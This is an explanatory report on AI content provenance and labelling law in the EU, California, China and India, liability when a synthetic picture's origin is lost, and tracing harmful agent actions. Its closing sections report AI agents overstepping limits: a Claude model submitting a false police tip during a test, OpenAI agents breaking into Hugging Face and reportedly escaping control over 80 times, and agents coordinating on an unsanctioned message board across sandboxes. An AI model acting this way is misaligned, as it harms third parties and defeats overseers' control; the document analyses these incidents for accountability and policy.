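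The photographer is a deployer because she regularly sells pictures. The harbour in her picture doesn't exist, but the Commission counts a realistic picture of something that could plausibly exist as a deepfake if the picture would mislead people. She would therefore probably have to label it, and hiding its origin would break the law as well as her contract with the library.

The law may not deter her much. The maximum fine is the higher of 15 million euros and 3% of annual turnover, but for small businesses it is the lower of the two. EU law normally treats self-employed people as small businesses. If she turns over 20,000 euros a year, her maximum fine is 600 euros, far below the 5,000-euro loss that would make lying unprofitable in the earlier example.

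Text has a wider exception. Deployers don't have to label it if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission says the review must at least include fact-checking, so a report with invented references, like Deloitte's, would be hard to defend.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts, turns these general duties into specific steps. It is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply with Article 50, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate.

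In most cases, the Code requires two layers of marking: signed, time-stamped metadata and a hidden watermark. A chatbot's answer needs only a watermark because free-form text can't carry metadata, and very short answers need neither. The same text in a PDF or Word file needs both layers. A system in a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, needs only one layer.

Freshfields notes that the first draft required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", but the final Code makes both optional. A log is the record most likely to link the harbour picture to an account.

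The marks should survive cropping, rotation, compression, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. That qualification could excuse many failures, since Meta's detector often missed heavily cropped pictures.

Detectors must generally be free and open to the public, although companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts, as Anthropic does. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. One option is a readable "signpost" in the picture that identifies for software which company's detector to use. The school-book publisher would then not have to try one website after another.

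A company that withdraws its detector without replacing it must give the detector to the authorities. There would then still be a way to check an old schoolbook, though the publisher might have to ask a regulator to run the check.

### Marks made by somebody else

The European Commission's Code also covers marks made by other companies' systems. If someone puts a marked picture into a signatory's AI tool, the tool should keep the existing metadata marks if this is technically feasible and the marks follow an open standard. It may change them if necessary to keep the information accurate. Signatories' terms of use or documentation must also forbid deliberate removal of marks, and signatories must not offer or promote tools whose purpose is to bypass them.

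These rules have three gaps. The duty to preserve marks covers only metadata, so a second AI tool could overwrite the first one's watermark. The ban on removal depends on terms that the photographer accepted when she installed the app, but that the library, the designer and the publisher never accepted. The ban also covers only intentional removal, so it excludes software that drops metadata while shrinking a picture.

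Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, another law firm's analysis, makes a similar criticism, finding that the Code gives "limited comfort" about how marks will fare across a fragmented online environment.

### A SalamPix chain under the EU rules

SalamPix's pictures reached European newsrooms before Article 50 applied. The table shows how the European Commission's guidelines would treat a similar chain now.

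| Party | Role under the AI Act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Company that offers the image generator | Provider | Mark the output, unless it doesn't offer the system in the EU and the picture got there only through incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use |
| Person who generates the picture for work | Deployer | Label a deepfake if they are in the EU or foresee its use there |
| Photographer who passes it off as his own | None, unless he also used AI on it | None |
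| Iranian agency | None | None |
| French, German and Dutch agencies | None | None, but the Commission "strongly" encourages them to keep marks |
| Magazine or broadcaster | None | The same, though media law or press codes may require a label |
| Large social network | None for spreading the picture | Reduce systemic risks under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, possibly by labelling deepfakes |

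The rules require the person who generates the picture to label it, and that person may be a propagandist in Tehran. They don't extend this duty to the European agencies that regulators could easily reach. Regulators may also be able to reach the generator's developer. One SalamPix picture contained traces of Flux 2, whose developer is German. But people can download some versions of Flux and run them on their own computers. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but not models or components that somebody else still has to build into a system.

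An agency's duties depend on how it uses AI itself, not on what it sells. Shutterstock is a provider when customers generate pictures with its tool, but not when a contributor uploads an AI-generated picture. A magazine that uses AI to substantially change the background of a news photograph may become a deployer and have to label the photograph.

Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* notes that a company that commissions an advertisement similarly isn't a deployer if it doesn't decide or control whether and how the agency uses AI. This discourages clients from asking about AI, because a publisher that asks and directs its use may take on a legal duty that it would avoid by never asking.

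The European Commission expects deployers in complex chains to protect their labels, for example through contracts with distributors. A film studio might be able to negotiate such terms, but a part-time photographer can't impose them on Adobe.

The brochure case, in which a design agency failed to pass on an illustrator's email, mostly falls outside the labelling rules. Drawings that look hand-made may not be realistic enough to count as deepfakes, so the illustrator may not have had to label them. The generator's provider would still have had to mark them, but the agency wouldn't have had to keep the mark.

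There are good reasons not to treat intermediaries as deployers. An agency that receives 60,000 pictures a day can't know how each was made, and a fine for every mistake could drive small agencies out of business. But keeping a mark already in a file takes much less knowledge than finding an unmarked fake. A narrower rule could require professional distributors to pass on any standard AI mark or declaration they receive. It wouldn't have stopped SalamPix if the files arrived without either, but it would prevent much of the accidental loss of marks and declarations.

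### California, China and India

California's SB 942 applies to companies whose image, video or sound generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in each file with the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. The law doesn't cover text. A second law, AB 853, moved the law's start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the date Article 50 also took effect.

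If a company licenses its generator to another business, the contract must require that business to keep the generator able to add the disclosure. A company that learns a licensee has disabled that ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. These rules could bind the phone app's developer, which licenses the generator, but they don't bind the designer, who licenses only a picture.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 also sets duties for social networks, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute and let users inspect it. Where technically feasible, they must also not knowingly strip it out. A large stock library might count as a file-sharing service, but a freelance designer clearly doesn't.

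China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, already give distributors a more active role. AI services must add metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a content number. Online platforms must then check uploaded files and attach one of three notices:

- AI-generated, if the metadata identifies the file as AI output
- possibly AI-generated, if only the user has declared it
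- suspected AI-generated, if the platform finds other signs of AI

A stock library that distributes uploads online to the Chinese public would probably have to do this. The last notice is the kind of weak signal that Young and colleagues would rather leave to investigators, and some honest photographers will probably find it on their work. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a mark. This ban applies to the photographer and the designer, but it doesn't cover a mark lost without malice when software resizes the image.

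India's amended rules for online services took effect on 20 February 2026 and cover realistic synthetic pictures, video and sound. Services that let people make such content must label it and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. They must not let anyone change, hide or remove these marks for any reason. This ban applies to online services, not to a photographer who uses ordinary software on her own laptop. It is less clear how far it applies to a library that only distributes pictures. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer.

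Suppose the harbour photographer uploads her picture with its AI metadata intact, and the library's software strips the metadata while making a smaller copy. The library hasn't broken the EU's AI Act. In California, from 2027, it would be at fault only if it counted as a covered platform and stripped the data knowingly. In India, whether it was at fault would depend on whether the ban covers the library.

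In China, the library should have read the metadata and labelled the picture before shrinking it. Of the four approaches, this one handles accidental loss best because it doesn't depend on the metadata surviving every later copy. It works less well if the photographer removes the metadata first, since the library then has only her declaration and any signs of AI it can find.

### Marks that could identify a source

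Durable marks can endanger people who have good reason to stay anonymous. A film-maker in a repressive country might protect a witness by replacing her face with a synthetic one. The European Commission treats blurring a face as standard editing but lists face replacement as a change that providers must mark. If the mark contains a unique identifier, the police could use it to ask the AI company whose account generated the face.

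WITNESS (2026) raised the privacy problem in its comments on the second draft of the EU Code. The draft dealt with privacy in its measures on watermarks and logs, but not in its measure on signed metadata, which WITNESS called the primary way to comply. WITNESS thought general data protection law was not enough because people disagree about which signed metadata counts as personal data, so companies would follow different practices.

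The final Code partly meets this objection. It encourages companies to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If personal details are strictly necessary or the user asks for them, the Code recommends keeping them separate from the AI mark. But this wording covers optional additions. The time-stamp is compulsory wherever the system knows the time, and it can help to identify someone.

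A small app that makes 10,000 pictures a day makes one every 8.6 seconds on average. A time-stamp accurate to the second would often match only one request in the app's log, and so identify a single account. At a million pictures a day, about 12 pictures would share each second, still few enough for an investigator to check.

Supporters of provenance marks reply that identity can be optional, and C2PA has dropped names from its specification. Later parties can also redact a location. The manifest records the removal, which could draw attention to a sensitive picture, but that record is much less dangerous than the location.

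The strongest reply is that a mark should identify the tool and not the person. The European Commission says that Article 50 concerns how people made the content, not who made it, and that companies shouldn't process information about the creator in order to mark the content. Similarly, California's law requires a company's public detector to show data about the system but not data that could reasonably be linked to a particular user.

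Detectors create a privacy risk because a journalist may have to upload a leaked picture to check it. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to delete submitted content immediately after the check, though they may briefly keep minimal traffic records for security.

These answers protect a source better from a stranger who inspects the file than from a government that can demand the company's logs. A Chinese AI service may supply a file without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep a log for at least six months. Users of such services must register under their real identities, so a content number and a log may be enough to identify the user.

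Keeping names in a log that companies open only under a court order is a reasonable compromise where courts are independent. Where they aren't, it is safest for companies to delete the log before a court can order them to open it. But if companies deleted these logs everywhere, the school-book publisher couldn't find out who made its harbour picture.

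## Who is liable when the origin was lost on the way

Someone harmed by an AI-generated picture has to find a person or company to sue, which is difficult once the record of where the picture came from is lost.

### The harbour master and the envelope

In a second hypothetical case, a German news magazine prints a photograph of a harbour master taking an envelope of cash from a man on a quay. The harbour master is a real person, and she loses her job, but the meeting never happened. A freelance photographer sent the AI-generated picture to a small foreign agency as his own work. That agency passed it to a large German agency, which sold it to the magazine. The file has no manifest, and no public detector finds a watermark in it.

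A party is causally responsible for a harm if its actions helped cause it. Accountability is a duty to explain what one did and why. Liability is a duty to pay for the harm, or to obey a court order to stop it. These can fall on different parties. Here the photographer, both agencies and the magazine helped cause the harm. The large agency may be the only one that can explain how the picture reached the magazine, and the magazine may be the only one with enough money to compensate her.

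Without a record of the picture's origin, she can't question the photographer or sue him, because the credit line names only the large agency. She also can't prove which company's model made the picture. Many legal claims depend on what a person knew or should have known, and she can't easily show what anyone knew. The best evidence that the photographer knew is the request he typed, which is in the log of a company she can't identify.

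### Agency privilege

The magazine is the easiest party to find. According to lecture notes from Universität Greifswald (2026), German newspapers, broadcasters and journalistic websites must check the truth, content and origin of news before they distribute it, with as much care as the circumstances require.

Agency privilege relaxes this duty by letting a publisher use material from a recognised news agency without verifying it again. No statute contains the rule; German courts developed it over about fifty years, as Melcher explains in Kaptur. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted it because publishers couldn't report fully and promptly if they had to verify everything themselves.

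The privilege therefore protects the reliance on a supplier's name that makes provenance laundering possible. But it doesn't remove the duty of care, which rises with the damage a report could do to someone's reputation. A picture of an official apparently taking a bribe needs more checking than a picture of a sunset, even if both come from the same agency. The magazine could have telephoned the harbour master before publishing. If she now shows that she was in hospital that day, the magazine has a concrete reason to doubt the picture and loses the privilege if it leaves the picture online.

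News agencies can face court orders of their own. Scheuer (2003), in *Constitutional Court Discusses News Agencies' Duty of Care*, describes one that complained to the Constitutional Court about injunctions from two Hamburg courts. The Constitutional Court declined to take up the complaints.

Melcher gives dpa, Reuters, AP and AFP as examples of privileged agencies. It is less clear how a court would treat a picture database that mostly resells its partners' files. A stock library that disclaims responsibility for its captions would be a poor candidate for that privilege.

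### Contractors, chatbots and indemnities

Most suppliers in a picture chain are independent businesses. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a company is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, but not for those of an independent contractor unless, for example, it chose the contractor carelessly. A publisher that replaces its picture researchers with a freelancer may therefore shift some of its liability to somebody who can't pay. This matters less in defamation, because a magazine can itself be liable for printing a false accusation, whoever supplied the picture.

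A company can't treat its own AI system as an independent contractor. In the 2024 Canadian case Moffatt v Air Canada, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this case together with Mobley v Workday, in which a US federal court let a claim proceed that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. If that argument succeeds, an injured person can sue the AI supplier as well as the company that used its product.

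In May 2026 a Munich court barred Google from spreading false statements about two publishers in its AI search summaries. According to Politik & Kultur's *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen*, the court held that Google was creating its own content, so the limited liability of search engines didn't apply. The ruling would help less against the model company in the harbour master's case, because that company sent one picture to one customer and other people published it, whereas Google showed its summaries to the public itself.

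Contractual indemnities, including the liability letters some German magazines have reportedly requested, determine which business bears the cost afterwards. The harbour master isn't a party to them, so the magazine can't answer her claim by pointing to the agency's promise, though the agency might end up paying for her compensation.

### What the new product liability rules change

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products does much more for people who can't see into a supply chain. It covers products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day under neither the old law nor the new one.

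The directive treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

Suppose a phone app identifies mushrooms from photographs. It sends each photograph to a routing service, which passes it to one of three companies' models. The app tells a user that a death cap is edible, and she eats it and spends a month in hospital. If the log showing which model answered is gone and all three are equally likely, each has a one-in-three chance of having given that answer. She would then lose against all three companies in a court that requires her to show which one was more likely than not responsible.

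Under the directive, the app's developer is the manufacturer and is liable for defects in the components it builds in. A digital service counts as a component if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, and the model fits that description. If she can identify the company behind the model, that company may be liable too, in which case she can claim the full amount from either.

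The directive also makes her case easier to prove:

- Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the app was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the app obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
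- If the app was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Lost records can still weaken the claimant's case, because a company has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that deletes its logs after thirty days may have nothing to disclose and may escape the presumption for withholding evidence. The last presumption partly makes up for this, because missing logs add to her difficulty in proving her case, but she still needs some evidence that the app was at fault.

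She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be liable. A supplier therefore can't run out the three years by staying hidden. But claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, even if she hasn't found the supplier.

Contracts can't reduce her rights against any of these companies, but they can affect the companies' claims against each other. A developer that has compensated her can normally try to recover the money from the model company, but not if the model company was a small business when it put the component on the market and the developer had agreed to waive the claim.

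### Name your supplier or pay

One rule in the European Union's directive would suit provenance particularly well. If an injured person can't identify a manufacturer, importer or similar company in the EU, she can ask a distributor to identify one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month is itself liable for the damage.

Each distributor only has to identify its immediate supplier. If the rule applied to the harbour master's picture, the magazine would name the large agency, the large agency would name the small one, and the small one would name the photographer. If each took a month to answer, the harbour master would have the photographer's name within three months. A company that couldn't find its record would have to pay, so she could still claim from that company if the trace failed, unless it was insolvent.

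But the rule doesn't apply to her case. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not damage to reputation. It does cover medically recognised psychological illness, but the illness would have to come from a defective product. The definition of a product includes software and digital files that control manufacturing machines, and a news picture is neither. The image generator is software, so in theory she could claim against its maker. She would then need the name of the model again, and a generator that draws what a customer asks for may not be defective. If the photographer used free, open-source software from a developer with no commercial purpose, the directive doesn't cover it.

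### Article 25 of the AI Act

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act divides duties along the supply chain for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. A company takes on all of a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out making its system high-risk. Suppliers of components must agree with the provider in writing on what information and help they will give. Free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are mostly exempt.

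A recruitment firm that sells another company's screening system under its own name becomes responsible for that system. The written agreements also let each provider trace the system one step further back.

Article 25 gives injured people no right to compensation, though breaking the safety rules for high-risk systems could help a claimant prove a defect under the product liability directive. The article also doesn't cover ordinary image generators, so it doesn't help the harbour master. The amendment that gave existing systems more time to start marking their output also postponed the high-risk rules, so few disputes about Article 25 will reach the courts soon.

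### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law began as bill AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Suppose the photographer lives in California and asked for a picture of the harbour master at work, and the model added the envelope. He can't defend himself by blaming the model. The law still allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, so he could argue that he had no reason to expect the envelope. That would be hard to argue after he had looked at the picture and sold it as a photograph.

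Defendants may also present evidence that another person or company was at fault. In a long chain, an app's developer can't blame the AI, but it can blame the model company, the routing service or the user. If the logs are gone, the injured person may have no way to show that the developer is wrong. AB 316 probably doesn't affect the agencies in the harbour master's case, since reselling a picture is hardly "using" AI.

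Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents AB 316 as a simple guardrail that will last as the technology changes. It probably will, because it doesn't depend on how any AI system works. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill sets out the existing general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The plaintiff must still prove that lack of care, and AB 316 doesn't help with this or require anyone to keep a log.

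### Whom the harbour master can sue

The table applies these rules to the parties in her case.

| Party | Basis for a claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine | It published a serious accusation without asking her about it | Agency privilege, until it has a concrete reason for doubt |
| Large agency | It distributed the picture and owes a duty of care of its own | She may have to show that relying on its partner was careless |
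| Small agency | It accepted the picture without finding out how it was made | She has to learn its name and perhaps sue abroad |
| Photographer | He passed off a synthetic picture as his own photograph | He is hard to find and may have no money |
| Model company | Its model produced the picture | Nobody knows which company it is, and it published nothing |

She has a good chance of getting the picture taken down, because only the magazine or the large agency has to act. Compensation is much less certain. If a court finds that the magazine reasonably relied on the large agency and the large agency reasonably relied on the small one, the two parties she can reach owe her nothing. The small agency and the photographer may owe her a great deal, but she may never collect it. Each finding could be fair to the party concerned and still leave her with a loss she did nothing to cause.

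### Should every party share the loss?

Melcher wants the whole chain to share responsibility so that every party has a reason to check. He adds in Kaptur that sharing it keeps each party's burden manageable, and that making one party responsible for everything would leave the others with no reason to look closely.

The opposing view, from the economic analysis of law, is that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". An example shows why sharing the loss can fail. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is a fake that causes a loss of 20,000 euros, so the average loss per picture is 20 euros. The small agency can catch every fake by asking for the original camera file and talking to the photographer, for 8 euros per picture. Anyone further along would have to spend 30 euros on forensic tests.

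If the small agency bears the whole loss, it will spend 8 euros to save 20. If the photographer, the two agencies and the magazine share the loss equally, each bears 5 euros per picture. The small agency won't spend 8 euros to save 5, and none of the others will spend 30. Together they then lose 20 euros per picture, which the small agency could have prevented for 8.

Melcher's side has two good replies. The first is that the parties could share the cost of the check as well as the loss. If each paid 2 euros, all four would be better off, and BVPA's point that customers must be ready to pay for stricter checks amounts to the same proposal. But the magazine can't pay for the small agency's checks unless it knows the agency exists, and in a long chain it often won't.

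The other reply is that the cheapest checker may not be able to pay. If the small agency has only 5,000 euros, it can lose at most 5,000, an average of 5 euros per picture, so it again has no reason to spend 8. Putting all the liability on such a firm would leave the harbour master with a judgment she can't enforce.

A court could avoid part of the problem by making a party pay only if it skipped a check it should have made. If the small agency then owed the full 20,000 euros, it would have a strong reason to check, provided it could pay. The small agency is in the best position to find out whether a camera took the picture, but the magazine can more easily ask the harbour master whether she took the money, so its duty would be to check the accusation. "The party best able to prevent the loss" may therefore be two parties.

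### Dividing it by knowledge and control

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. The proposal concerns regulation rather than claims for damages, and the regulated firm that uses the AI would keep the main responsibility. It assumes that no party has all the relevant information. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and users may not know about those weaknesses. Some risks appear only when several companies' components interact, so nobody could have passed on a warning. Holding one party wholly responsible would make it answer for things it could neither know nor control.

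Under this approach, the photographer would bear most of the blame for the harbour master's loss, since they knew the picture was synthetic and could have said so. The small agency would come next if it never asked for the camera file. The model company would probably bear little blame unless it had ignored signs that the customer was making pictures to harm real people.

This is fairer than an equal split, but it has two serious difficulties. The first is that basing liability on what each party knew would give agencies a reason not to ask about AI, as the EU's labelling rules already do for clients. Courts can deal with this by treating a party as knowing whatever it would have learned by asking an ordinary question, the same standard that separates laundering from an innocent gap in the record.

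The second difficulty is proving what each party knew and controlled. In a laundered chain those facts are missing, and the harbour master is the person least able to find them.

Under the product liability directive, an injured person can recover the full loss from any liable company, which can then pursue the others for their shares. The same arrangement would make sense for pictures, because suppliers know their own contracts and can insure themselves, while the harbour master had no part in choosing the suppliers. The main objection is that publishers would refuse pictures from small agencies and unknown photographers, including honest ones in places like wartime Iran. The Constitutional Court allowed agency privilege for a similar reason.

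A reasonable compromise would keep the privilege but let a publisher or agency rely on its supplier only if it could name that supplier within a month and produce whatever the supplier had told it about the picture's origin. This would require little more than invoices and saved emails, and a party that kept neither would be liable. Some photographers would be in danger if their names came out, so a court would need the power to receive a name in confidence.

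### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts have had little chance to decide how far a developer is liable for harm caused by an AI agent that nobody told to cause it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought such a case. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

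California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

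California wants a court order that would change how OpenAI works. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices in question. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the state is asking for restitution and for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible.

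The penalties depend on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $200,000 each, which would hardly affect the company. If the court instead counted each customer who relied on a misleading safety statement as a violation, a million such customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion for each entity.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on any of the claims.

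The case is likely to depend largely on foreseeability. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's contrary argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, can't be foreseen unless people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Blycha and colleagues answer that the kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable under the law, but not the exact way it came about. Companies have published reports of agents that exceeded their instructions, so anyone who deploys an agent should know that it might do so. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is one of the risks the company has to guard against.

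The second argument is more persuasive against a developer that tests hacking skills with the usual safeguards removed than against a small business whose bookkeeping agent broke into a server. Blycha and colleagues also regard it as an open question whether deployers should be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took every reasonable precaution. They warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents unless companies had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They have an interest in the answer because they are promoting a legal registry for agents that they designed, but insurers would still need some way to tell whose agent had caused a loss.

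AB 316 may play only a small part in the case. OpenAI doesn't blame the agents in its public reply, and the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which fits a suit by Hugging Face more naturally than one by the state. The EU's product liability directive wouldn't help Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim under it for their own losses.

The suit also shows that a company can acknowledge its causal role and still face complaints about accountability. OpenAI announced in July that its agents had carried out the attack, but Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

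The complaint also names "Does 1–100", placeholders that California plaintiffs can use for defendants they can't yet identify. The harbour master could sue an unknown photographer this way if she had grounds to sue there, and then ask the court for subpoenas to the agencies. The placeholders are a precaution for the state, which has already named OpenAI as a defendant. Someone harmed by an agent running through a shadow API might have only placeholders to name at first.

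## Tracing harmful agent actions in recent incidents

Before a plaintiff can replace a placeholder in a lawsuit with a defendant's name, someone has to find out who was behind the agent. The question "who did this?" usually has one answer when a person breaks into an office, but it becomes four questions when an AI agent causes harm, and different companies may hold the answers.

### Four questions

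| Question | Why it matters | Where the answer is likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| Which model chose the action? | Other users of the model may face the same risk | Log of the company that ran the model |
| Which running instance? | Its history shows what it was told to do and what else it did | Log of the software that ran the agent |
| Which operator? | The operator gave the agent its task and access | Account, payment and contract records |
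| Which developer or host could have prevented it? | The answer affects who should pay and what should change | No single record, but settings, instructions and earlier warnings help |

A running instance is one copy of a model working on one task, with its own instructions and history. A large company may run thousands at once, and they can behave quite differently.

Suppose a travel firm's agent makes 300 false bookings at a hotel in one night. If the hotel learns which model the agent used, it can warn the developer, but it needs the operator's name to know whom to bill. The instance's log might show that an employee asked for three rooms and that the agent kept retrying after an error message. Working out who could have prevented the bookings takes judgement as well as records. The developer may have known about such repeated attempts, or the company hosting the agent may have switched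 off a limit on bookings.

### What an action leaves behind

A model acts on a website by producing text that specifies an action, such as which form to fill in and what to write there. The operator's software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then specifies the next step. One action can therefore leave traces in the logs of the company running the model, the operator, and the website.

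Content marks rarely add anything. A manifest is attached to a file, so a request to a website or a command to a server doesn't come with one. A watermark needs more text than most actions contain. One of the incidents below involved a false police tip of a little over 30 words. If 65% of its words were favoured under the red-green method, its score would be about 1.7, and roughly one in 22 human-written tips of that length would score as high by chance. At that threshold, a tip line that received 1,000 such messages a year from real people would wrongly flag about 45. Commands, like other computer code, are even less suitable for watermarking.

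A long blog post is an exception, because a watermark could show whose model wrote it, though not who the operator was.

The website usually gets evidence more useful than a watermark: a network address, the exact time and perhaps an account name. The request may also include the name of the software that sent it, but that name can be false.

### How far the comparison with pictures holds

An agent that doesn't disclose its operator is much like a photographer who leaves the AI box empty. Disclosure is voluntary in both cases, and the recipient can't tell whether someone hid the information or just left it out.

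The comparison also holds when an intermediary reissues a request under its own account. If a reseller does this, the model company's log shows only the reseller. Similarly, if an agent works through another company's server, the target may see only that server's address. More can be lost than with a picture, because the harbour photographer's new file still had the original pixels, and perhaps a watermark in them, while a reissued request may contain no trace of the first sender. The two requests can then be linked only if the intermediary logged both.

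At the receiving end, actions are often easier to trace than pictures. An editor can accept a picture without recording it, whereas web servers commonly log every request automatically. These logs show when each action happened, so an investigator can compare the victim's log with a suspected operator's. Suppose a company's agents, doing unrelated work, send requests during one second in every ten. A single attack event would coincide with one of those requests by chance 10% of the time, but the probability that twenty events scattered over several days would all coincide is negligible, at 0.1²⁰. Timing therefore makes a long attack easy to match to the right log. It is weak evidence for a single form submission, though identical wording in both logs would confirm the match.

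A server's owner can also refuse anonymous visitors, as banks do, but this isn't always desirable. A police tip line that demanded identification would lose frightened witnesses, and many open-source software projects accept work from people who use pseudonyms. An account name also doesn't prove who acted, since an agent that uses somebody else's password will appear in the log as that person.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

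At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through the Philadelphia Police Department's website for unsolved murders. The tip was written as if from a witness who had seen a person "matching the description" near the scene of a killing. Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page didn't contain a description of the killer.

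Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that the company found it in its own test logs. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records. The system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

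A single company, Anthropic, could answer all four questions because it had developed the model, written the instructions, run the test and kept the log of the run. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The police could confirm only that the message had arrived.

Tracing the tip took little of the 81 days. Most of them passed before anybody noticed there was something to trace, and another nine passed before anybody called the police. A better identifier on the request might have helped the police, but only if somebody had looked at a message in the spam folder.

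The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company says it notified every government agency involved, but it doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders can't compare Anthropic's account with the organisations' records.

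### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed its intruder much sooner. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out a break-in "end to end". According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and thought the attacker's software resembled a security research tool. Hugging Face therefore knew that an AI had broken in and roughly what kind of system it was, but not whose it was. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

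Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had contained the attack eight days before the announcement.

It is less clear when OpenAI first knew. According to a timeline from the security company Rescana, OpenAI found supporting evidence in its internal logs on 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face's announcement. Smith, in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't connect its agent with the attack until several days afterwards. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them, and has said that its own security team found the unusual activity. If OpenAI made the connection only after reading the announcement, a victim that kept quiet might never have learned who attacked it.

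Neither company could have fully reconstructed the incident alone, because Hugging Face had the record of what happened on its servers and OpenAI had the record of which agents were acting and what they were trying to do. Hugging Face published a 23-page reconstruction in late July with OpenAI's help, Fortune (2026) reported. In a later analysis, Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

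Identifying the instances responsible took much more work than identifying the company. OpenAI's technical report attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. At least one of them concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of it. The model's name alone would not have been enough to distinguish that agent from the ones that took part.

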